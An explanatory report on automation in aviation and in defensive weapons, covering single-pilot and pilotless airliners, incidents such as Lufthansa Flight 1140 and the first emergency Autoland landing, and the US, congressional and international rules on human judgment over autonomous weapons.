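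| A pilot on the ground assigned to one flight throughout | Saves no pilots and makes teamwork harder |

None of these avoids the problem that the only pilot might collapse at any moment, including during take-off. The aircraft would then have to abandon or continue the take-off, choose an airport, fly there and land without a pilot. Rutten and colleagues conclude that it would need almost full autonomy, leaving the pilot mainly to monitor it and make decisions when something unexpected happens. Research on complacency has shown that people do this job badly. Much of the work needed to remove the second pilot would therefore also be needed for an airliner with no pilot.

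In 2020, an Airbus test aircraft took off and landed automatically, using cameras to recognise the runway. It relied on machine learning, which regulators do not yet know how to certify for such a critical task. An airliner with nobody in the cockpit would also need protection from false navigation signals, and some way to deal with a fire, a violent passenger or a failure that no programmer anticipated.

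### Lufthansa Flight 1140

On 17 February 2024, an autopilot kept an airliner steady while the only pilot in the cockpit was incapacitated. The aircraft, a Lufthansa Airbus A321, was flying from Frankfurt to Seville with 199 passengers and six crew. According to the Spanish investigators' report, IN-001/2024, the captain went to the toilet and the co-pilot had a seizure soon afterwards. The co-pilot moved some of the controls without meaning to, but the autopilot stayed on.

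When the captain returned, the co-pilot did not answer the door. The captain tried the normal entry code several times, a flight attendant called the cockpit, and the captain then entered an emergency code that opens the door after a delay. Before the delay ended, the co-pilot, pale and sweating, managed to open the door himself. The aircraft had flown for about ten minutes with no pilot able to control it. The captain diverted to Madrid, where the co-pilot went to hospital. Doctors had not previously detected his condition.

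The autopilot worked well, which supports the manufacturers' claim that an aircraft with no faults needs little from its pilots in cruise. But there was no engine failure, bad weather or controller's instruction to handle, and the autopilot could not have landed the aircraft by itself.

The delay is more worrying for solo cruise. Nobody outside the cockpit knew about the emergency until the captain tried to return. If a pilot had a seizure at a random moment in a 150-minute solo period, the other pilot would not be due back for another 75 minutes on average. An alarm could shorten the delay greatly, but only if it detected the seizure.

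### Two people in the cockpit

The Spanish investigators asked EASA to have airlines reconsider the risk of leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit, even briefly. EASA had earlier recommended that two authorised people always be in the cockpit, after the co-pilot of a Germanwings A320 locked the captain out in March 2015 and deliberately flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. In 2016 it changed this advice and let airlines decide after assessing their own risks.

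On 18 May 2026, EASA (2026) revised the bulletin again and restored the original recommendation. According to Báo Gia Lai's *Bảo vệ buồng lái khi nguy cơ đến từ chính phi công*, at least one of the two people must be a pilot at the controls, the other can be a flight attendant, and the measure is also meant to limit the danger if a lone pilot suddenly collapses. The bulletin does not ban solo cruise, but following it would require someone to sit with the lone pilot throughout the rest period, which would remove part of the saving.

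A second pilot can also endanger the flight. On 30 September 2026 a flydubai aircraft bound for Tel Aviv diverted to Saudi Arabia after its co-pilot allegedly attacked the captain with an axe. Gulf News' *flydubai incident* reports that one of the two pilots travelling to operate the return flight used the access code to enter the cockpit, and that he, a flight attendant and several passengers restrained the suspect. The two return pilots landed the aircraft. No court has yet tried the allegations. If they are true, the case is a reason to make sure other people can reach the controls, though most flights do not carry a spare crew.

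### The first emergency Autoland

Garmin's Autoland, available on some light aircraft since 2020, can land a plane without a pilot, which the autopilot on Flight 1140 could not do. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically if the pilot seems to have stopped responding. It selects an airport based on the weather, fuel and runway length, reports its actions to air traffic control, lands, and stops the engines.

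Autoland first landed an aircraft in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A twin-engined Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland switched itself on because of the low cabin pressure, and the pilots chose to leave it on while they dealt with a complicated situation among mountains and cloud. Autoland landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

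The pilots were conscious and could have switched Autoland off at any time, although early reports described them as incapacitated, partly because Autoland had automatically radioed that to controllers. The landing shows that the system can manage an entire diversion outside a planned test, but the pilots were there to correct a mistake. The radio message also illustrates the detection problem that NLR identified, because Autoland acted on the cabin pressure and could not detect that both pilots were alert behind their masks. Assuming incapacitation was reasonable, since an unnecessary landing is much less dangerous than an unconscious crew.

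One success is also very little evidence of reliability. At 95% confidence, the system could still work in only 5% of emergencies. Garmin's test flights make such a low rate extremely unlikely, but they cannot show that a similar system on an airliner would save 98% of flights, let alone 99.9%. A King Air is also slower and lighter than an airliner and can use far more airports.

### Whether passengers would accept it

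Even if pilotless airliners were safe, passengers would have to be willing to fly on them. In a 2017 survey by the Swiss bank UBS of about 8,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Australia, 54% said they were unlikely to take a flight without a pilot, and 17% said they were likely to. About half said they would not buy a ticket even if it were cheaper. Younger and better-educated people were more willing.

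Two years later the engineering software company Ansys published a survey of about 22,000 people in Europe, the United States and Asia, in which about 70% said they were ready to fly in an autonomous aircraft in their lifetime. Opinion probably did not change that much in two years. Respondents asked about their lifetime could imagine decades of successful flights first, while the UBS question prompted people to think about buying a ticket. The Ansys survey also covered more countries, including China and India. Ansys sells software to companies that develop autonomous vehicles, so it had an interest in the higher figure.

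Feelings matter as well as price and age in whether people are willing to fly on autonomous airliners. In a 2019 study, Rice, Winter and colleagues found that people were more willing if they knew more about the technology or thought it would be fun, and less willing if they felt afraid or distrusted new technology. This fits Fischhoff and Slovic's finding that people tolerate familiar risks more readily than unfamiliar ones.

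Both surveys asked people about an aircraft they had never seen. Many cities now have driverless metro trains, and passengers mostly board them without much thought, though a train, unlike an airliner in flight, can stop safely when something fails. Willingness to fly could rise in the same way after years without an accident, or fall sharply after a single crash. Neither survey can show whether a pilotless airliner would be safe, and a regulator should not treat public acceptance as evidence of safety.

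## How much human control the rules require over defensive weapons

The crew of a friendly fighter can't avoid an air defence battery as easily as a passenger can refuse to board a pilotless airliner, and they depend on the rules about what the battery may do by itself. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general laws of war apply to them, as to any weapon, but the most detailed public rules are national, and the best known is the American Directive 3000.09.

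### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It is meant to make failures that lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful, and it doesn't ban any type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, called the revision "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The text grew from 15 pages to 24, with new ethical principles, a flow chart and a working group to advise on reviews (Breaking Defense, 2023).

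The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a missile sent to find any tank of a given model is autonomous. A system with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, such as Patriot, counts as autonomous.

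Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but don't have to control it manually. For example, a ship's captain who expects an attack and switches a Phalanx gun to automatic has exercised judgment, even if the gun fires an hour later without anyone approving the shot.

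*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) points out that the phrase still lacks a clear definition. Flexible wording lets one policy cover both a tank's protection system and a long-range missile. It also makes it hard for anyone outside the Pentagon to show that a weapon breaks the rule.

The rules require testers to try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for instructions. Its controls must show clearly what the system is doing and how to switch its functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators are suitably trained, test the weapon again after software changes, and watch for changes in its surroundings that call for more tests. If the Army had fully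 met these requirements in 2003, Patriot crews would have been much better prepared for a false track or an unexpected launch.

The directive sets no maximum rate of mistakes, leaving officials to decide what level is acceptable. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which explicitly does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing. This is sensible because holding fire can also kill people.

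### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

Most new autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Before formal development, the Pentagon's heads of policy and of research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before it enters service, the head of policy, the vice chairman and the head of acquisition must all approve it. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and has passed a legal review. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures requires a new review.

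In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. Congress has since passed laws that require the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver, to report changes to the directive within 30 days, and to report every year until 2029 on its approval and use of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Little public evidence shows how strict the reviews are. Before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed to FedScoop that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review process (*Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*). DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon refused later that year to discuss reviews of particular weapons. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials have rejected a design or sent one back for changes.

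In 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials in charge of ten of the Pentagon's 300 or more AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six had identified risks in using their project in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring it after deployment. The Pentagon division that helps teach its AI guidelines had filled only three of ten authorised posts. The survey was about voluntary guidelines that are separate from the directive, and some of the projects were at an early stage or were not weapons. The answers therefore don't prove that anyone broke the directive, but a review that relies on monitoring is less useful if nobody knows who will do it.

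### The exemption for defence

Many of the weapons described earlier can skip the senior review. The exemption covers autonomous weapons that an operator supervises, that select only "materiel" targets (equipment, not people), and that defend a base or a crewed vehicle locally against a "time-critical or saturation" attack. A time-critical attack leaves too little time for a person to decide, and a saturation attack involves more targets than people can handle. These weapons still need testing and a legal review, and people must still exercise appropriate judgment over their use.

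Restricting targets to equipment removes much of the moral difficulty. An anti-ship missile carries nobody, so destroying it harms no one unless debris lands on people. But crewed aircraft are also equipment, so a weapon that meets this condition can still kill the people inside its target, as happened in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

A weapon's computer has better evidence of whether an object is a threat when it defends a fixed place, or a small area around a moving ship, than when it searches for targets. An object flying just above the waves towards a warship at 300 metres a second is seldom harmless, so its approach is itself a reason to fire. The crew can also warn friendly aircraft to stay out of the area. When the computer searches for targets, it has to judge an object such as a parked lorry by its appearance, because the lorry isn't attacking.

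Covering a smaller area for a shorter time also reduces the number of things a weapon can mistake for targets. Suppose, with invented figures, that one harmless object resembling a target appears every hour in each 1,000 square kilometres. A gun that covers a circle two kilometres in radius for ten minutes would encounter about 0.002 of them. A drone that searches 1,000 square kilometres for two and a half hours would encounter 2.5, or about 1,200 times as many, so it would have far more opportunities to make a mistake even if its software were equally accurate.

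The operator must be able to stop the weapon "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A Phalanx crew can do this by stopping the gun after its first mistaken burst. A tank's protection system meets the condition only if one mistaken shot counts as acceptable damage, or if the crew switch the system off before that shot.

Most of these conditions disappear or weaken when a military uses similar technology to attack.

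| | Ship's gun firing at incoming missiles | Similar technology sent to find targets |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Missiles, which carry nobody | Vehicles, radars or buildings, often with people in or near them |
| Evidence of hostility | The object is flying at the ship | The object looks like a known type of target |
| Place | A few kilometres around the ship | Wherever the weapon searches |
| Duration | Seconds or minutes | Up to several hours |
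| Stopping it | The crew can cut its power | Often depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam |
| Cost of not firing | The missile may hit the ship | Usually a missed opportunity |

War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* similarly notes that automated air defences already complete engagements without human intervention, but only in a narrow range of circumstances and under limits a person has set beforehand.

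Whether a weapon is defensive is an imperfect test of how dangerous it is. An autonomous torpedo hunting warships in an empty ocean might threaten fewer bystanders than a defensive battery under a busy air route. The exemption applies even when friendly or civilian aircraft share the sky, the condition that made Patriot's automatic mode so dangerous in 2003.

The 2023 revision also widened the exemption, which in 2012 covered only crewed bases and vehicles. The weapon can now be away from the base it protects, as part of a network, so its operators may no longer be able to reach it and switch it off by hand. The exemption also now covers the defence of drones and uncrewed vessels on operations.

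Automatic fire is harder to justify when it protects an empty boat. In the earlier example, a 9% chance that an object was a missile was enough to justify firing to protect 20 soldiers. If the boat is empty and only the lives at stake in the engagement count, no probability short of certainty would justify the risk to a friendly fighter's crew. Losing the boat would sometimes endanger people elsewhere, but the military should have to show this in each case, and an exemption from senior review makes it less likely to do so.

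### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the military's use of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers". The updated directive must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. The memorandum doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force, but it requires testing and requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct them.

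A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to object. Gallego (2026) argued that weakening the reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. He also warned that countries hosting American forces might expel them or close their airspace after such an accident, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by deceiving a hastily tested weapon. He asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

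Gallego's strongest point is about deception, because hurried testing is unlikely to find the weaknesses an enemy would look for. His objection to the deadline is weaker, because a quick revision could keep the existing safeguards or add to them, and the order for a yearly review makes sense for technology that changes so fast.

A Pentagon official responded to these concerns in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* by saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is wrong if "in the loop" means approving each target. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon covers systems that select and engage targets without such approval, and Phalanx and Patriot have had automatic modes for decades. Horowitz, who had left the government by then, told NOTUS that the revision did not particularly worry him because he trusted the military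 to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress could help by writing the human role into law.

Other commentators wanted the revision to clarify what the directive covers. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions, because people often confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposed treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as part of the weapon. This would draw more attention to the computer's part in decisions that a person formally approves, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode.

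The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and no revised directive appears to be public. The latest version known to be available from the Pentagon dates from January 2023. On 23 September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the 2023 senior review as in force. This is only indirect evidence that the directive is unchanged, and the Pentagon could have issued a revision without publishing it. If it did, the law requires it to tell the defence committees in Congress within 30 days.

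### New doctrine on targeting and drones

The military had already changed another important document, its doctrine on choosing targets, without announcing it. It approved the new edition in April 2026, and Bloomberg obtained it and reported on it in June. According to that report, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a new chapter describes present systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions". The chapter predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that faster warfare and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

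This would not be new for air defence, where crews have been on the loop for decades. But the doctrine concerns targeting in general, including attacks on buildings and vehicles where no missile is seconds away and the argument from speed is much weaker. The chapter describes a possible future and doesn't authorise any weapon, so the directive's reviews would still apply. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but NDTV reported that it did not supply those guidelines. The Pentagon responded that its AI did not select or strike targets autonomously.

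A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 affects defensive weapons more directly. It aims to speed up approval of counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon said the memo did not alter the rules for operating these systems, and that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

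The six deaths at Port Shuaiba in March show why approval decisions should account for the danger of delay, since a defensive system can't protect anyone until it is approved. Avoiding duplicate reviews is also sensible, provided that reviewers treat a move to a place with much more friendly or civilian air traffic as a material change. A counter-drone gun that is safe in a desert could be dangerous beside an airport.

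### What Congress has proposed

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the "appropriate levels of human judgment" requirement and the existing review process into law. The text Senators Coons and Reed had introduced would also require personnel to "consistently monitor" any AI-enabled autonomous weapon in use (U.S. Senate, 2026). Liang reports that the committee's version would require a way for people to intervene or end an attack, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets.

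This would be stricter than the directive, which lets senior officials approve an autonomous weapon that nobody can stop after launch. Most defensive weapons could comply easily because their operators are nearby, but a long-range weapon could not comply if the enemy were jamming its radio link.

The draft also includes a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be its most useful provision, because nobody knows how often defensive weapons nearly hit the wrong target or how often crews correctly hold their fire. Airlines learn a great deal from near misses. However, the draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had asked to cut by two-thirds.

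The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more freedom. The department would have to write its own update to the directive and extend it to AI used in planning missions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Over the summer, Liang said it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would become law.

### The Geneva talks

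Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts took over the talks in 2017. In 2023 its members agreed to draw up elements of a possible agreement before the convention's review conference in November 2026, but they left open whether the agreement would be legally binding.

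The experts proposed banning the use of weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restricting the use of others. The group's 2025 working text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed limits on a weapon's targets, how long and over what area it operates, and the scale of its use. Most defensive systems already work under such limits.

Countries disagree mainly over whether the rules should be legally binding. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and many others want a treaty. The United States, Russia, India and Israel have opposed one, generally arguing that the existing laws of war are enough. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 for a resolution urging the experts to complete their elements with a view to future negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Far fewer countries have called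 for a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons; the Congressional Research Service counts about 30.

The November 2026 conference extended the experts' mandate until 2028. Because the convention works by consensus, any member, including those with the most advanced weapons, can block a treaty. Supporters could negotiate one outside the convention, as happened with the bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The rules would probably be stronger, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties and might stay out of this one too.

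### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which helps governments interpret the laws of war, made its own proposal in 2021. It wants a treaty with two prohibitions and a set of restrictions:

- A ban on autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain.
- A ban on autonomous weapons that people design or use to target human beings.
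- Limits on all other autonomous weapons, including their targets, area, duration and scale of use. They should operate only where civilians are absent, and a person should be able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

In October 2023 the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general jointly urged governments to agree on a treaty by the end of 2026. Governments have not agreed on one.

The proposal would leave most current defensive weapons in service. It resembles the American exemption, which covers human-supervised weapons used for local defence against equipment, but the two differ in harder cases.

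| Weapon | Directive of 2023 | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun firing at missiles in open sea | No senior review if an operator supervises it | Allowed within limits |
| Battery firing automatically under an open air route | No senior review if it meets the same conditions | Not allowed until the airspace is clear of civilians |
| Drone that searches for enemy radars | Senior review | Allowed only with strict limits on area, time and surroundings |
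| Gun that selects people as targets | Senior review | Banned |
| Weapon whose effects are unpredictable | Should fail testing or review | Banned |

The rule about civilians is the best part of the proposal for air defence, because it deals with the danger that the American exemption leaves out. It could also be the hardest to follow. If missiles are fired at a city before controllers can clear the airspace, a crew that waits for the last airliner to leave may let a missile kill people on the ground. A treaty could require countries to close their airspace as soon as they expect an attack, which Iran failed to do before its forces shot down Flight 752. The treaty might still have to let crews fire with an operator's approval in the first minutes of a surprise attack.

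A ban on weapons that target people would not necessarily protect military crews. A fighter jet or tank is a military object, so a weapon might still be allowed to attack it automatically and kill the people inside.

### The case for letting weapons decide

Speed is the most convincing reason to let a defensive weapon fire by itself. Requiring approval for each shot against several supersonic missiles would either get people killed or lead the operator to approve shots without checking them. This reason applies only when the attack is fast or large. If the threat is a single slow drone ten minutes away, the operator has time to check it before deciding whether to fire.

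Automation also protects people under attack. A tank's protection system can save a crew who did not see the rocket coming. Soldiers have a strong claim to such protection, and a government that sends them into danger would need a very good reason to withhold it.

Machines may eventually make fewer mistakes than people. In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the US government argued that automated identification and engagement could let weapons hit military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has added that a machine doesn't feel fear or anger and doesn't need to fire to protect itself. The *Vincennes* gives this argument some support, because the ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing while the frightened crew believed it was descending. But one case doesn't show that computers would be right more often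 than people, and Patriot's computer misidentified the Tornado.

### The case against it

Unpredictability is the main practical objection, particularly to learned software that an enemy is trying to deceive. Some AI companies share this concern. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical for defence but said that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In February 2026 the Pentagon rejected the limits Anthropic wanted on military use of its models. Human Rights Watch, in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), took this as a sign that the department was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The decision is worrying, but it doesn't show that defensive weapons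 have become less safe, and the Pentagon is not publicly known to use such models in autonomous weapons.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who is accountable if an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The programmer may not have foreseen the deaths, the commander may not have been able to prevent them, and punishing a machine is pointless. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon is wrong if nobody can fairly be held responsible for its decisions.

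The American directive requires the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to use it with appropriate care, which partly settles who is at fault when something goes wrong. An officer who leaves a battery in automatic mode under an open air route has made a reckless choice that a court can judge. But a crew may follow their training exactly and still kill someone, as Hawley thought the Patriot crews had done. The fault then lies with the officials who accepted known weaknesses in the software and training, and armies seldom punish decisions made by so many people over so many years. Recording who accepted each risk would help more than insisting that the last operator was in control.

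The moral objection would apply even if the machine never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, then a UN human rights investigator, argued in 2013 that a machine should not have the power of life and death over people, because it cannot understand what it means to take a life. On this view, letting a computer select a person for death treats that person as an object.

Critics reply that an artillery shell doesn't consider its victims' humanity either, and that the dead gain little from having been chosen by a tired 20-year-old soldier. But a person decides where to aim the shell and can refuse, which is valuable even though soldiers don't always do it. The objection that a machine can't consider its victims' humanity barely applies to a weapon that destroys incoming missiles. It applies somewhat more to one that attacks crewed aircraft automatically, and fully to one that picks out human beings.

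### Certifying the weapon instead of each shot

Cummings, an automation researcher and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks the debate focuses on the wrong safeguard. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argued that "meaningful human control" has no agreed definition and that people often make poor decisions under stress and time pressure. She proposed "meaningful human certification" instead. Before using an autonomous weapon, a military would have to show through rigorous, objective testing that it performed better than people in the same circumstances. She did not claim that today's weapons would pass, and she considers current computer vision too unreliable for many of the tasks militaries might give it.

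This proposal has people make the decision when they have time to think. It also requires evidence, whereas someone who knows nothing about the target can satisfy a rule that a person must press a button.

Certification is hard, however. Testing for rare false engagements would take far more friendly flights than one campaign provides, and nobody has a reliable error rate for human crews to compare the result with. The certificate may also go out of date quickly. Wood and Hamilton point out that militaries have good reasons to retrain AI systems on recent data from a war, but that testing one version can take longer than developing the next. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review continues throughout development. This could catch problems early, but an adviser who has helped shape a weapon may be slower to criticise it, so a separate team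 should still make the final decision.

A more basic problem with certification is that it covers the weapon, while much of the danger comes from the situation in which the weapon is used. Patriot could have passed a fair test against ballistic missiles and still have been unsafe in automatic mode over Iraq, where friendly flights vastly outnumbered missiles. Someone has to decide each day whether the conditions of the test still hold. Certification would therefore be valuable alongside a commander's judgment about when to use a weapon, but a poor substitute for it.

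### What the public thinks

Public opinion may matter legally as well as politically. Under the Martens Clause, part of the laws of war since 1899, people remain protected by "the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific treaty applies. Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that widespread public disgust at these weapons is a reason to regard them as unlawful. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can ban a weapon by itself, and an opinion poll is at best a rough measure of the public conscience.

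In a survey of 28 countries published in 2021, the polling company Ipsos found that 61% of people opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war and 21% were in favour. In a similar survey two years earlier, two-thirds of opponents said that letting machines kill would cross a moral line, and about half said that the weapons would be unaccountable. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty, commissioned both surveys. Ipsos asked about systems that select and attack targets without human intervention, and didn't distinguish a gun that shoots down missiles from a drone that attacks people.

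Before he joined the Pentagon, Horowitz tested whether such distinctions matter to the public. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), he ran two survey experiments in which Americans read different descriptions of autonomous weapons. People were much more willing to use the weapons if doing so would protect American troops, and more supportive of developing them if other countries or armed groups were developing them too.

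Because Horowitz varied the descriptions at random, the difference in answers probably came from the descriptions rather than from differences between respondents. This suggests that the opposition in general surveys is real but depends on what people imagine the weapon doing. However, supporting a weapon that protects troops doesn't mean accepting a particular error rate, and a respondent who imagines a missile heading for a ship may not be thinking about the airliner behind it.
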